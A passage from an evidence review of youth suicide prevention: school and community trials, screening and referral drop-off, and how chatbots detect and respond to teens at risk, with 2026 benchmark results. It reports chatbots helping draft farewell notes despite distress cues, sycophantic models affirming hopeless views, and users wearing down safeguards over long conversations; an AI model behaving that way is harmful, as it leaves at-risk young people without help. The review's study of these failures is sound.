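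Wyman, Brown and Lomurray (2010), in *An Outcome Evaluation of the Sources of Strength Suicide Prevention Program*, tested the program over four months in 18 high schools, with 453 peer leaders and 2,675 other students. Trained peer leaders were more likely than untrained ones to refer a suicidal friend to an adult. Across the schools, students became more likely to believe that adults would help a suicidal classmate, especially students who had had suicidal thoughts. The trial tested for changes in these attitudes and behaviours, and was too short to show much about suicide attempts.

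A second trial followed 40 high schools in New York and North Dakota over two school years. Its registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Effectiveness Trial of Youth Suicide Prevention Delivered by Teen Peer Leaders*, lists suicide attempts as the main outcome. *Impact of Sources of Strength on adolescent suicide deaths* (Wyman, Cero and colleagues, 2023) reports that more students turned to adults for support in the first year, and that the data suggested this support reduced attempts. In the second year, many schools stopped following the program closely and the gains disappeared. By the end, the program had not reduced attempts overall.

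The program may even have harmed some ninth graders, who are mostly 14 or 15. The possible harm appeared in schools that did not carry out the recommended student-led campaigns. A half-finished campaign might bring up suicide without giving younger students the adult connections that are supposed to follow, but the trial did not test this explanation. Poor delivery also did not occur at random, since a school that loses its staff advisers or goes through a difficult year may run a weaker program and have more distressed students for the same reason. The warning is still worth taking seriously, because ordinary schools will usually have less support than schools in a trial.

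The developers then expanded the training and resources for the adults who guide the peer leaders. A third trial tested this version in 20 Colorado schools from 2017 to 2019, with 6,539 students, 348 peer leaders and 122 adult advisers (Cero, Delgado and colleagues, 2025, *RCT of Sources of Strength Testing Impact on Suicide Attempts*). Students in the program schools had 29% lower odds of reporting a new attempt at the follow-ups 12 and 18 months after the start. If about 29 in 1,000 students would otherwise attempt suicide, as in the national figures for one year, this reduction would mean that about 8 fewer would do so.

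Unlike SEYLE, this trial included students who had already attempted suicide. Sources of Strength's *A Summary of Current Evidence-Based Research* (2025) quotes the researchers as finding similar effects for students with and without an earlier attempt, and across gender, grade and ethnicity. But the benefit may not have reached students with more severe histories of sexual violence, who are at higher risk of suicide. A campaign about trusted adults may offer little to a student who has been abused by an adult or a classmate.

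The Colorado result has two weaknesses. The researchers paired 22 schools, but two control schools dropped out before completing the first survey, leaving 11 program schools and 9 control schools. Scott LoMurray, a member of the Sources of Strength team, also co-wrote the paper. The result may still be right, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the program would be valuable.

The closest thing to such a replication is an Australian trial led by the Australian National University. According to Black Dog Institute's *The Sources of Strength Australia project* (2023), 1,633 students in 13 schools took part. The program had no significant effect on their intentions to seek help and did not change whether they reported seeking it. But staff and students said in interviews and comments that people at their schools had begun to talk more openly about suicide and mental health.

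This trial was much smaller than planned. ANZCTR's *The Sources of Strength Australia Project* (2016) gives a target of 4,800 students in 16 schools, almost three times the number that took part. But the program is supposed to work largely by making students more willing to seek help, so a null result on help-seeking still counts against it. The investigators suggested that the program may be better suited to disadvantaged schools, where fewer students already have an adult they trust.

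These trials make it likely that Sources of Strength can reduce suicide attempts in American high schools that deliver it well. The average school would probably see a reduction smaller than 29%, because the earlier 40-school trial found no overall benefit and the improved version has succeeded in only one trial.

### Four deaths in three trials

Deaths by suicide are so rare that even a trial with thousands of students may record none. Wyman and colleagues therefore combined the three American trials, which covered 78 high schools. Each school had to report any student death by suicide to a safety committee, so the count of deaths does not depend on surveys. The researchers stopped counting once the control schools began the program. They measured exposure in student-years (one student enrolled for one year).

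| Trial | Student-years with program | Deaths | Student-years without program | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 schools in three states, 2007–09 | 3,834 | 0 | 2,763 | 0 |
| 40 schools in New York and North Dakota, 2010–15 | 11,632 | 0 | 11,785 | 1 |
| 20 schools in Colorado, 2017–19 | 6,110 | 0 | 4,624 | 3 |
| Total | 21,576 | 0 | 19,172 | 4 |

Control schools account for 19,172 of the 40,748 student-years, or about 47%. If the program made no difference and each death were equally likely to fall in any student-year, the chance that all four deaths would occur in control schools would be 0.47 to the fourth power, or about 5%.

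In their published tests, Wyman and his colleagues made similar comparisons within smaller groups. When they included all 78 schools and compared those in the same state and trial, the p-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. They also ran a stricter test on the 72 schools assigned in matched pairs, comparing each program school only with its partner. The p-value was 0.150, which is not significant.

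The stricter test had almost no chance of reaching significance. If the program does nothing, a death in a pair of equally large schools is equally likely to occur in either one. Even if all four deaths occurred in the control schools of such pairs, the probability of that happening by chance would be one half to the fourth power, or about 6%. The nonsignificant result is therefore only weak evidence against the program.

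There are two better reasons to doubt the 5% figure. First, it covers only the chance that all four deaths would fall in control schools. Adding the chance that all four would fall in program schools raises it to about 13%. Second, two of the deaths occurred at the same Colorado school, eight months apart. The calculation treats them as unrelated, but one student's death can raise the risk for others at the same school. Counting them as one event leaves three events, and the chance that all three fall in control schools is about 10%.

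Chance could also explain why the program schools had no deaths. At the recent national rate for ages 15 to 19, 9.4 per 100,000, we would expect about two deaths in 21,576 student-years, and about a 13% chance of none if the program had no effect. The control schools had a rate of 20.86 per 100,000, about twice the national rate, mainly because of the three deaths in Colorado. That unusually high rate accounts for some of the gap between the groups.

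Sources of Strength, the organisation that runs the program, presents these results more confidently than the researchers do. It calls the program the first universal one to achieve a statistically significant reduction in youth suicide deaths in a randomised trial, and in that passage it does not mention the non-significant test. Wyman and his colleagues describe a promising signal and say that any definitive claim will probably require much larger studies, such as a statewide rollout in random order. Their caution fits the data better, because four deaths are too few to show whether the program prevents most suicides, a few or none.

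### Communities funded under the Garrett Lee Smith Act

Evidence on a much larger scale comes from American counties, although they were not randomly assigned. Since 2004, the Garrett Lee Smith Memorial Act has funded youth suicide prevention through grants to states, tribes and colleges. According to MDedge, a medical news service, the grants support gatekeeper training along with public awareness campaigns, screening, crisis lines and links to mental health care.

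*Impact of the Garrett Lee Smith youth suicide prevention program* compared counties where the grants had funded gatekeeper training with counties where they had not, using statistical matching to allow for many background characteristics, including earlier death rates. In the year after the training, the funded counties had 1.33 fewer suicide deaths per 100,000 people aged 10 to 24. Adult suicides and young people's deaths from other causes did not differ significantly. If the funded counties had just been getting richer or safer, these other deaths should have fallen too.

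The same grants were followed by fewer attempts. *Effect of the Garrett Lee Smith Memorial Suicide Prevention Program* compared 466 funded counties with 1,161 similar ones, using survey answers from about 57,000 and 84,000 people respectively. MDedge reports about 5 fewer attempts per 1,000 people aged 16 to 23 in the funded counties. This difference is roughly 375 times the difference in deaths in the previous comparison. The national ratio of attempts to deaths is also several hundred to one, so the two estimates are consistent.

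The effect on attempts was gone after one year, according to the Athena Forum's *Suicide Prevention Program Produces “Significantly Lower Suicide Attempt Rates”*. The researchers suspected that communities had lost focus once the initial activities ended. In the 40-school trial of Sources of Strength, the benefit also disappeared as schools did less.

Longer funding seems to help. *Long-term impact of the Garrett Lee Smith Youth Suicide Prevention Program* (Godoy Garraza, Kuiper and colleagues, 2019) tracked suicide deaths up to 2015. One year after the activities, funded counties had 0.9 fewer deaths per 100,000 young people, and their rate was still lower after two years, according to the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center's summary, *Impact of the Garrett Lee Smith Youth Suicide Prevention Program*. Communities with four consecutive years of activity had a larger total reduction of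 3.32 deaths per 100,000 over four years (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 5.03), according to ACAMH's *Long-term youth suicide prevention programs can have sustained effects*. The study estimated that the program had prevented nearly 900 deaths by 2015, according to MDedge's *US youth suicide prevention saved nearly 900 lives*.

These are large effects for a program that reached only some of the adults in each county. Five fewer attempts per 1,000 is about a sixth of the national yearly rate among 12- to 17-year-olds, and the modest changes in trained adults' behaviour seem unlikely to explain that alone. The other funded activities may account for much of the reduction. The evaluations can't separate their effects from those of gatekeeper training, because the researchers used the training mainly as a sign that a county was running the wider program.

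Some of the effect may also reflect differences that matching did not account for. Communities that win a grant and keep it for four years probably have more committed officials and better services for young people. The comparison with adult deaths would not reveal an advantage that helps only young people. The evaluations therefore support sustained, broad programs for young people, but they provide little evidence about the effect of gatekeeper training alone.

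### Why teaching students may work better than training adults to watch

The clearest reductions in suicide attempts come from programs that teach students, either directly, as YAM does, or through peer leaders, as Sources of Strength does. No randomised trial reviewed here shows that training adults alone reduces attempts. The evidence that the two approaches differ is indirect, because the SEYLE trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from QPR, which trains adults, but there are good reasons to expect a difference.

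One reason is that students can act earlier than an adult watching for warning signs, who can help only after a student is in trouble and shows it. Students who learn to cope with a crisis or ask for help may never reach that point, and they do not need anyone to notice. Students also spend far more time with each other than with any teacher, so a friend may hear about suicidal thoughts that no adult would.

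Programs for young children show that prevention does not require detection. The Good Behavior Game helps first-grade teachers reduce disruptive behaviour. Hill and colleagues report that children from one group who played it had a lower risk of a suicide attempt by ages 19 to 21, but the result depended on the statistical model, and the effect in a second group was smaller and not statistically significant. Hill's own study followed 376 people from Seattle schools. Those who had been taught social skills, and whose teachers and parents had been trained in managing behaviour, reported less suicidal thinking and behaviour between ages 21 and 39. That study was small and its final comparison was not randomised, so it adds only modest support.

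Teaching warning signs may be useful as well as teaching skills, at least when the person who learns the signs is the student at risk or a close friend. The Signs of Suicide program teaches high school students to recognise signs of suicide in themselves and their friends and to treat them as an emergency. Aseltine, James and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the SOS suicide prevention program*, randomly assigned 4,133 students in nine high schools and found significantly fewer attempts in the program group after about three months. A later trial also found fewer attempts over three months, but no reduction in suicidal ideation or planning. Nobody has shown that the effect on attempts lasts beyond a few months.

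Adults matter in the peer programs too. In the 40-school trial of Sources of Strength, the first-year benefit seemed to come from students getting more support from adults. The program also did better in Colorado after its developers gave the adult advisers more training. Sources of Strength encourages students to approach an adult, whereas QPR relies more on the adult to spot the student. This fits the communication model from Cobb County.

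A chatbot could use part of this approach. It can help a teenager practise coping with a crisis or work out what to say to a parent, and it can suggest telling a friend. But it talks to one person at a time, in private, so it can't easily change what a whole school considers normal. If teenagers take their problems to it instead of to each other or to adults, it could weaken the connections that Sources of Strength tries to build.

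## Recognising risk in a conversation and asking about suicide

A gatekeeper's first two tasks are to recognise that someone may be suicidal and to ask them about it. In tests, current chatbots respond well to plain statements of suicidal thoughts. They do worse when the signs are indirect, build up over a long conversation or appear within an ordinary request, which is when a human gatekeeper would most need to ask.

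### How a chatbot service detects risk

The chat model is the first part of the service to check for signs of risk. It processes the conversation so far each time it writes a reply, and its developer trains it to respond differently when the text suggests risk. OpenAI, for example, writes detailed guides to sensitive conversations and to good and bad replies, and uses them to train its models and measure their performance. The chat model is the only part of the service that can ask a natural follow-up question, but if it misses a hint, it will continue with whatever the teenager requested.

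Some services therefore add a classifier, a separate program that scores messages for signs of suicide or self-harm. When the score passes a threshold, the service acts regardless of what the chat model wrote. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) compares companies' public policies as of early 2026. Anthropic's classifier triggers a banner with crisis resources. Google's policy for Gemini is to redirect a flagged user to crisis information instead of continuing the conversation. Meta offers a classifier to outside developers, who can use it to block harmful replies or leave it off.

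The company has to choose the threshold for flagging a conversation. OpenAI says it must accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations. Because dangerous conversations are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly people who are not at risk.

Some warning signs only become clear across several chats. A teenager might mention feeling hopeless on Monday and make a request on Thursday that looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries" for such cases. These are short, factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier safety concerns. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious risk.

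In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because an error in a note from one conversation could distort how ChatGPT interprets a later one. Account information also affects which safeguards apply, but a service may estimate a teenager's age wrongly.

### Statements, hints and silence

An explicit statement, such as a teenager writing that they are thinking about suicide, is easier to detect than an indirect hint. Saltz and Leibowicz point to two indirect hints from a psychological theory of suicide: feeling like a burden on others and feeling cut off from them. According to the theory, the two together can lead to a desire for suicide. But plenty of teenagers feel lonely or like a burden without being suicidal, and many say they are "dying" of boredom or embarrassment, so a system that treated every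 such remark as a warning would usually be wrong.

A third kind of risk never appears in what the user writes. The strongest predictors of suicide are earlier attempts and self-harm, and most AI systems have no access to that history. Some people also hide suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. The Swedish medical notes suggested that clinicians face the same problem. Even a better classifier can't detect what a teenager hasn't written, so the AI can only find out by asking.

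To recognise risk, a chatbot has to work out whether a person may need help now, which is a more modest task than predicting whether they will die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Risk can also rise and fall within a single conversation.

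### Early tests of knowledge, consistency and teenagers' language

In March 2025, researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a standard test of how well they could judge whether replies to a suicidal person were appropriate. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) reports that two of the three scored close to mental health professionals or sometimes above them. But the researchers did not examine how the models themselves talk to suicidal people.

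In another 2025 study, Ryan McBain and his colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, for 9,000 answers in total. Repetition matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time, while a teenager usually sees only one answer. Clinicians had rated the questions by how much risk a direct answer would carry. ChatGPT and Claude always gave direct answers to the very low-risk questions and never to the very high-risk ones. For the questions in between, the clinicians' ratings did not reliably predict whether a model would answer directly. The companies have since replaced all three models, but newer ones would probably still have trouble with these intermediate questions, which could come from a student writing an essay or from a student in danger.

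For *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, Campbell, Babb and colleagues wrote prompts in the style of teenagers asking how to get help for a suicidal friend who had attempted before, and which signs to look for. Teenagers often ask for advice "for a friend" when the problem is their own. Two trained school counsellors rated the replies. In spring 2023, all three chatbots tested gave a hotline number, but only Bing gave 988 or further resources, and none addressed how dangerous the situation might be. When the researchers repeated the test with more chatbots in summer 2024, the replies were more comprehensive and put more emphasis on 988.

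These prompts are only a limited test of recognition, because the opening message already contains the word "suicidal" and the chatbot just has to respond to it. It is harder to notice that the friend may be the teenager who is writing, which a counsellor would probably ask about. The prompts also may not reflect how teenagers type, because adults wrote them.

### What the 2026 tests found

The largest recent test comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 model variants that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others released between May 2024 and July 2026. More than 30 clinical experts helped define 14 behaviours, and automated judges scored each conversation on those behaviours.

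The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support much more often than the previous generation did. Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing when the details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide, and some helped write farewell notes. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, says in Axios' *Study* (2026) that models are not good at detecting distress in such requests and help with the task anyway.

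This failure has no close parallel among teachers, because students rarely ask them to write a goodbye message. Developers train chatbots to complete tasks, and a polite, well-specified request does little to prompt a question about why the user wants it. Transluce found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, the consumer apps were not generally safer than the versions that developers use.

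A second test, *DistressBench* (2026), separates recognising a crisis from acting on it. It tested 25 models on 718 conversations written by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors. The conversations covered 23 kinds of suicide and self-harm situations, with users of different ages and at different stages of a crisis. In 35.3% of the cases where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one required resource step, such as naming the specific crisis service that the situation called for. The Chinese head teachers showed a similar gap between recognising risk and acting on it.

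DistressBench and Transluce give different impressions mainly because they use different standards. A model can avoid encouraging suicide in nearly every conversation and still leave out something a trained counsellor would have done, and a gatekeeper has to meet the counsellor's standard.

### What has replaced OpenAI's 91%

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. In a comparison of 630 responses, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and OpenAI has changed its tests.

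OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the models that ChatGPT adopted in August, contains the first results specifically for users under 18. The table gives the share of self-harm responses that did not violate OpenAI's policy.

| Self-harm test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficult conversations, general | 84.6% | 84.4% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
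| Difficult conversations, under 18 | not reported | 95.8% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Long simulated conversations | 81.6% | 83.9% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

OpenAI advises against comparing these scores with those from earlier reports. The scores do not estimate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose conversations that were difficult for its models and tested the models without the app's other safeguards. The difference between 97.7% and 98.7% for teenagers is not statistically significant.

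The new measure is also less demanding in one respect. The 91% was the share of responses that complied with *desired* behaviour. The newer figures count responses that are *not unsafe*, so a kind reply that gives no harmful information could pass without asking about suicide. The score of 98.7% for under-18s is good evidence that the model rarely says something OpenAI forbids, but much weaker evidence that it would make a good gatekeeper.

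In OpenAI's 2025 reviews, clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. With only two options, even random ratings would often match, so differences of a point or two between models deserve little weight.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm, both in the under-18 test and in the long conversations. It also did better on a newer test that is closer to recognising risk in real conversations. Usually no single message in this test reveals that the user may be in danger, so the model has to infer it from the whole exchange.

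Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded somewhat worse than earlier models to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It says it largely fixed this by updating the instructions the models receive in the Claude app. A company that builds its own chatbot on either model would have to write its own instructions. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, but teenagers may use its models through other companies' products.

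Independent tests of the finished products are also less reassuring than the companies' scores. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a failure at a later step, notifying parents.

### Why long conversations are harder

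Saltz and Leibowicz report that safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. A user may gradually persuade a model to break its rules, or a model that tends to agree with people may start to affirm a hopeless view that it should gently question. An early hint can also stop influencing the model's replies by the time a later request makes its meaning clear.

The drop for GPT-5.6 Sol in the table comes from a test of such conversations, in which the simulated user reacts to the model's replies and OpenAI checks every reply instead of only the last. The fall from 96.7% to 90.1% triples the share of unsafe replies, from 3.3% to 9.9%. If a conversation had ten replies and each failed independently, the chance that all ten were safe would be about 71% (0.967¹⁰) for the June model and 35% (0.901¹⁰) for its successor. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so more conversations than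 this would be free of them. Still, a score per reply makes a model look safer than a score per conversation would.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite this result. It had seen no increase in undesirable responses when it tested the model with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. That test is relevant evidence, but self-harm conversations are so rare that a modest increase would be hard to detect.

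OpenAI reports that its May 2026 changes to ChatGPT improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 50% within long conversations and, on GPT-5.5 Instant, by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several chats. Without the starting rates, we can't tell how many failures remain. A 50% improvement could mean going from 60% to 90% safe, or from 20% to 30%.

DistressBench roughly compares models from different companies. Models scored 68.5% on multi-turn conversations and 74.2% on single messages. The researchers could not establish why the scores differed, because the clinicians did not agree well enough when labelling individual turns.

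### Does asking about suicide cause harm?

Many adults worry that asking a teenager about suicide could put the idea in their head. Madelyn Gould and her colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (2005). They randomly assigned 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State to take a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, both groups took a survey that included the questions.

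The students who had been asked about suicide were no more distressed than the others, either right after the first survey or two days later. Since the first survey, 4.7% of those asked had thought about suicide, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Asking also did not harm the students at highest risk. Among students with symptoms of depression, those who had been asked were less distressed than those who had not, and among students who had attempted suicide before, those who had been asked reported less suicidal thinking.

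One trial of this size cannot rule out a small effect. A calculation from these percentages gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1 percentage point fewer students with suicidal thoughts to about 2.5 points more. But other research supports the trial's result. In *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014), Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of adolescents and adults, and none found a statistically significant increase in suicidal ideation among people researchers had asked about it.

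Campbell and her colleagues summarise the literature more strongly, writing that talking to young people about suicide does not increase the risk of *attempts*. That is probably true, but the trial and the review mainly concern thoughts and distress. Attempts are much rarer, so a study would need far more participants to detect a change in them. Campbell and her colleagues also note that suicidal adolescents often welcome the conversation. For a teacher who already has reason to worry, this evidence clearly favours asking.

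### What to ask

A direct question, such as "Are you thinking about suicide?", names suicide and does not suggest which answer the asker wants. A teacher who says "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" makes it easy to say no. Saltz and Leibowicz give "are you thinking of hurting yourself?" as an example of a gatekeeper's question, but this wording is ambiguous. Some young people hurt themselves to relieve emotional pain without wanting to die, so a yes could refer to self-harm or suicide. A suicidal teenager who does not self-harm might also truthfully say no.

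If the answer is yes, the gatekeeper needs to find out how urgent the situation is. Clinicians often use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which distinguishes a wish to be dead from thoughts of suicide, a plan, an intention to act and actual behaviour. A gatekeeper can cover similar ground in ordinary language:

- Are you having these thoughts now?
- Do you have a plan, and have you decided when?
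- Do you think you might act on it?
- Have you ever tried to end your life?
- Is anyone with you?

The chatbot should find out whether the teenager has a plan but has no reason to ask for details, which could lead to a discussion of methods. If the teenager plans to act tonight, or intends to act soon, another person needs to be with them right away. A teenager with a passing wish to be dead still needs an adult's help, but usually has time to choose which adult.

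A teenager's answers should affect how quickly the gatekeeper acts, but should never lead anyone to conclude that the teenager is safe. Clinicians disagree about whether to sort people into risk levels, because someone labelled "low-risk" may soon act on thoughts they did not mention.

### Does this evidence apply to a chatbot?

Some of the evidence on asking about suicide applies to chatbots. The students in Gould's trial were asked in a written survey, so the lack of harm did not depend on a sympathetic person asking the question. It's hard to see why the same words would become dangerous on a phone. Campbell and her colleagues cite research in which some people disclosed more to an AI system than they otherwise might, so a chatbot could sometimes get a more honest answer than a teacher.

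The trial supports the safety of asking the question, but it provides no evidence about the conversation that follows, which is the larger uncertainty. Unlike a survey, a chatbot responds when someone answers yes, and its response can vary from one conversation to the next. The students also answered at school, with adults nearby, whereas a chatbot may ask the same question of a teenager who is alone at night.

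Gould's students also saw the questions only once or twice, whereas a chatbot with a sensitive classifier might ask the same teenager every week, often because of a song lyric or a history essay. Repeated asking could teach the teenager to avoid certain words or to give whatever answer ends the questions, even if it doesn't cause suicidal thoughts. Teenagers could learn to do the same if answering yes alerts their parents.

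On this evidence, a chatbot is unlikely to harm a teenager just by asking about suicide when there is a specific reason to. It is much less certain that the teenager would answer honestly or that asking would lead to help. OpenAI's published scores don't show how often its models ask the question.

### An ambiguous message

Suppose a 15-year-old who normally uses a chatbot for chemistry homework writes late one evening: "can you write a goodbye message to my team, friday's my last day and i dont want anyone to feel bad." The student may be changing schools, or may be planning suicide. The table compares three replies.

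| Reply | If the student is changing schools | If the student is suicidal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes a warm goodbye message | Helps, with no delay | Helps with a farewell note and learns nothing |
| Declines and gives a crisis line | Confuses the student, who may trust it less next time | Offers a route to help, but does not find out how urgent the danger is |
| Offers to help, asks what is happening on Friday, and asks whether the student is thinking about suicide | Costs one slightly awkward exchange | Gives the student a chance to say so, and allows follow-up questions |

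The first reply is the failure Transluce observed. The second resembles the policy of ending the conversation once a classifier flags it, and could look safe in a test that only checks for harmful content. Only the third reply gathers new information, which is why gatekeeper training centres on it.

The chatbot could take a softer approach and ask only what is happening on Friday. That is less awkward for the many students who are changing schools, but a student who wants to hide suicidal thoughts can easily answer "moving away". Earlier conversations can help the chatbot choose. The softer question is a reasonable start if the student has only discussed chemistry. But if they wrote last week that everyone would be better off without them, the chatbot should ask directly about suicide and not treat a quick "no" as conclusive.

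## Persuading a young person to accept help and referring them to it

Suppose the student who asked for a goodbye message confirms that they are thinking about suicide. The gatekeeper must then persuade them to accept help and connect them with someone who can give it. Chatbots almost always name a crisis line at this point. What happens next depends mostly on the teenager and on services outside the chat, and many young people never reach those services.

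### Five steps that can each fail

| Step | What a chatbot can do | What it can observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone names a source of help | All of it | Its own reply |
| The young person agrees to use it | Ask what stands in the way and respond to the answer | What the teenager says, which may differ from what they do |
| One of them makes contact | Help write a message, or open the connection if the company has built one | A click or an answered connection, otherwise only the teenager's word |
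| A helper talks to the young person | Very little | Only what the teenager reports later |
| The care helps | Nothing directly | Only what the teenager reports later |

Chatbots are already good at recommending help when a teenager is explicit about suicidal thoughts. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Each conversation opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and the first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them. Nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource. Chatbots' referrals had many more gaps on DistressBench because it required the particular service each situation called for.

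A chatbot could learn more about the later steps by asking the teenager afterwards. The *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* from the Jed Foundation, a US youth suicide prevention charity, calls for follow-up messages 24 to 72 hours after a crisis. It also calls for companies to publish how often users connect to 988 or make a safety plan. Without such figures, a company can't tell how often users get the help its chatbot recommends.

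### How few at-risk pupils reached care in SEYLE

SEYLE's screening arm shows how many young people can drop out even when professionals make the referral. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviewed the at-risk pupils who accepted an invitation and referred them to treatment if they needed it. *The impact of school-based screening on service use in adolescents at risk* (Lustig, Kaess and colleagues, 2022) compared these pupils with at-risk pupils in the control schools.

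The definition of risk was so broad that a pupil could qualify through heavy media use or frequent bullying, so many probably did not need treatment. Pupils who reported current suicidality went through a separate emergency procedure in every school in the trial. Kaess, Schnyder and colleagues (2020) followed that group in *Twelve-month service use, suicidality and mental health problems of European adolescents*.

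| | Screening arm (broad risk) | Emergency procedure (current suicidality) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At-risk pupils | 1,314 | 516 |
| Attended the interview | 535 (40.7%) | 194 (37.6%) |
| Referred, among attenders with follow-up data | 149 of 535 (27.9%) | 71 of 136 (52.2%) |
| Used professional services within 12 months, among those referred | about 10% | 18 of 71 (25.4%) |
| Used professional services within 12 months, all with follow-up data | 53 of 1,314 (4.1%) | 45 of 362 (12.4%) |

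In the control schools, 40 of 1,269 at-risk pupils (3.1%) used professional services. The odds ratio for service use with screening was 1.40 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 2.22), so screening may have made no difference or may have roughly doubled a very low rate. Service use was 5.4% among pupils who attended the interview and 3.1% among those who did not. The latter rate was the same as in the control schools, which suggests that the invitation alone had no effect. The interview may have helped, but pupils who chose to attend may already have been more willing to accept treatment.

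The emergency figures are more relevant to a gatekeeper. Staff contacted the suicidal pupils directly, in most countries by phoning them and their parents, and reached almost 80%. Most of those who did not attend the interview were unwilling to, and fewer than 10% refused because they were already in contact with services. If the rates in the table apply to the whole group, about 38 of every 100 suicidal pupils attended the interview, 20 received a referral and 5 used professional services after the referral. A few others found care without a referral.

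Those who attended were more likely to use services than those who did not (19.1% against 8.4%), and the difference remained after Kaess and colleagues adjusted for symptoms and background. But attendance was not randomized, so motivation may still explain some of the difference.

Lustig and colleagues reported that more pupils came to the interview when the wait was short and when the interview was at their own school. A chatbot can therefore suggest seeing the school counsellor the next morning before suggesting an appointment across town.

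### When there is no service to refer to

Quinnett warns that referrals depend on available professionals. He says his own institute trained about 500,000 gatekeepers in 2019, while the supply of those professionals stayed limited or stagnant. On this view, finding more people at risk mostly lengthens waiting lists.

A chatbot could increase referrals much faster than any training course. Roughly 1.2 million people a week have ChatGPT conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in ten of them contacted a crisis line because of the chatbot, crisis lines worldwide would receive about 120,000 extra contacts a week. They would need more staff if chatbots became much better at persuading people to seek their help.

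This objection is strongest for specialist treatment, since a teenager doesn't need to join a waiting list to get help from a relative who can stay with them tonight or a teacher they trust. Quinnett's answer is a 14-to-20-hour course that prepares gatekeepers to do more themselves, including making safety plans and checking on the person afterwards. He had no outcome data for the course when he described it. A chatbot could also help write a safety plan, but a teenager may treat the plan as a replacement for the person who was supposed to see them.

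### Which kinds of referral do people follow?

Giving a teenager a phone number leaves them with the most to do, and most people who see one do not use it. The Dutch helpline 113 offers an anonymous online self-test for suicidal thoughts, which about 3,800 people complete each month. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) reports that 70% of them score as having severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

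There is less evidence from search engines and social media. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw crisis line information while searching about suicide called the line. Many social platforms automatically show a hotline when someone searches for or posts about suicide. But Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) note in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that few researchers have examined whether young people use it.

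People in crisis turn to family, friends or health care providers more often than to the 988 lifeline. *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults* reports that among adults who sought help in a crisis, 17.5% contacted 988, 39.8% turned to family or friends, and 53.2% turned to health care providers. MindSite News' *Are We Reaching People in Crisis* (2026) also reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988.

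Texting a crisis line may feel easier than calling, but obstacles remain. In a survey reported by MDedge of 118 Oregon adults aged 18 to 24 who had suicidal thoughts and financial stress, those who had never texted a crisis line doubted that it would work or felt embarrassed. Women and people already seeing a mental health provider were more likely to have texted one. Text lines may therefore miss many of the young men who have no contact with services and who make up a large share of those who die by suicide.

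#### A tailored suggestion

A chatbot can also ask what is stopping the person from accepting help and respond to that. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested a simple version of this on Koko, a peer support app whose users averaged about 18 years old in a separate survey. Software, with human moderators for uncertain cases, flagged 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. The app showed all of them a list of crisis services.

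The app also asked a randomly chosen half of users how likely they were to use these services. Only 21.8% said "very likely". Those who gave any other answer could choose from common reasons for hesitating and read a short reply to each. Slightly more than half said they only wanted to chat, 43% did not want the police called and 31% felt their thoughts were too intense. The reply about the police gave the rate of emergency visits as fewer than 1% of cases.

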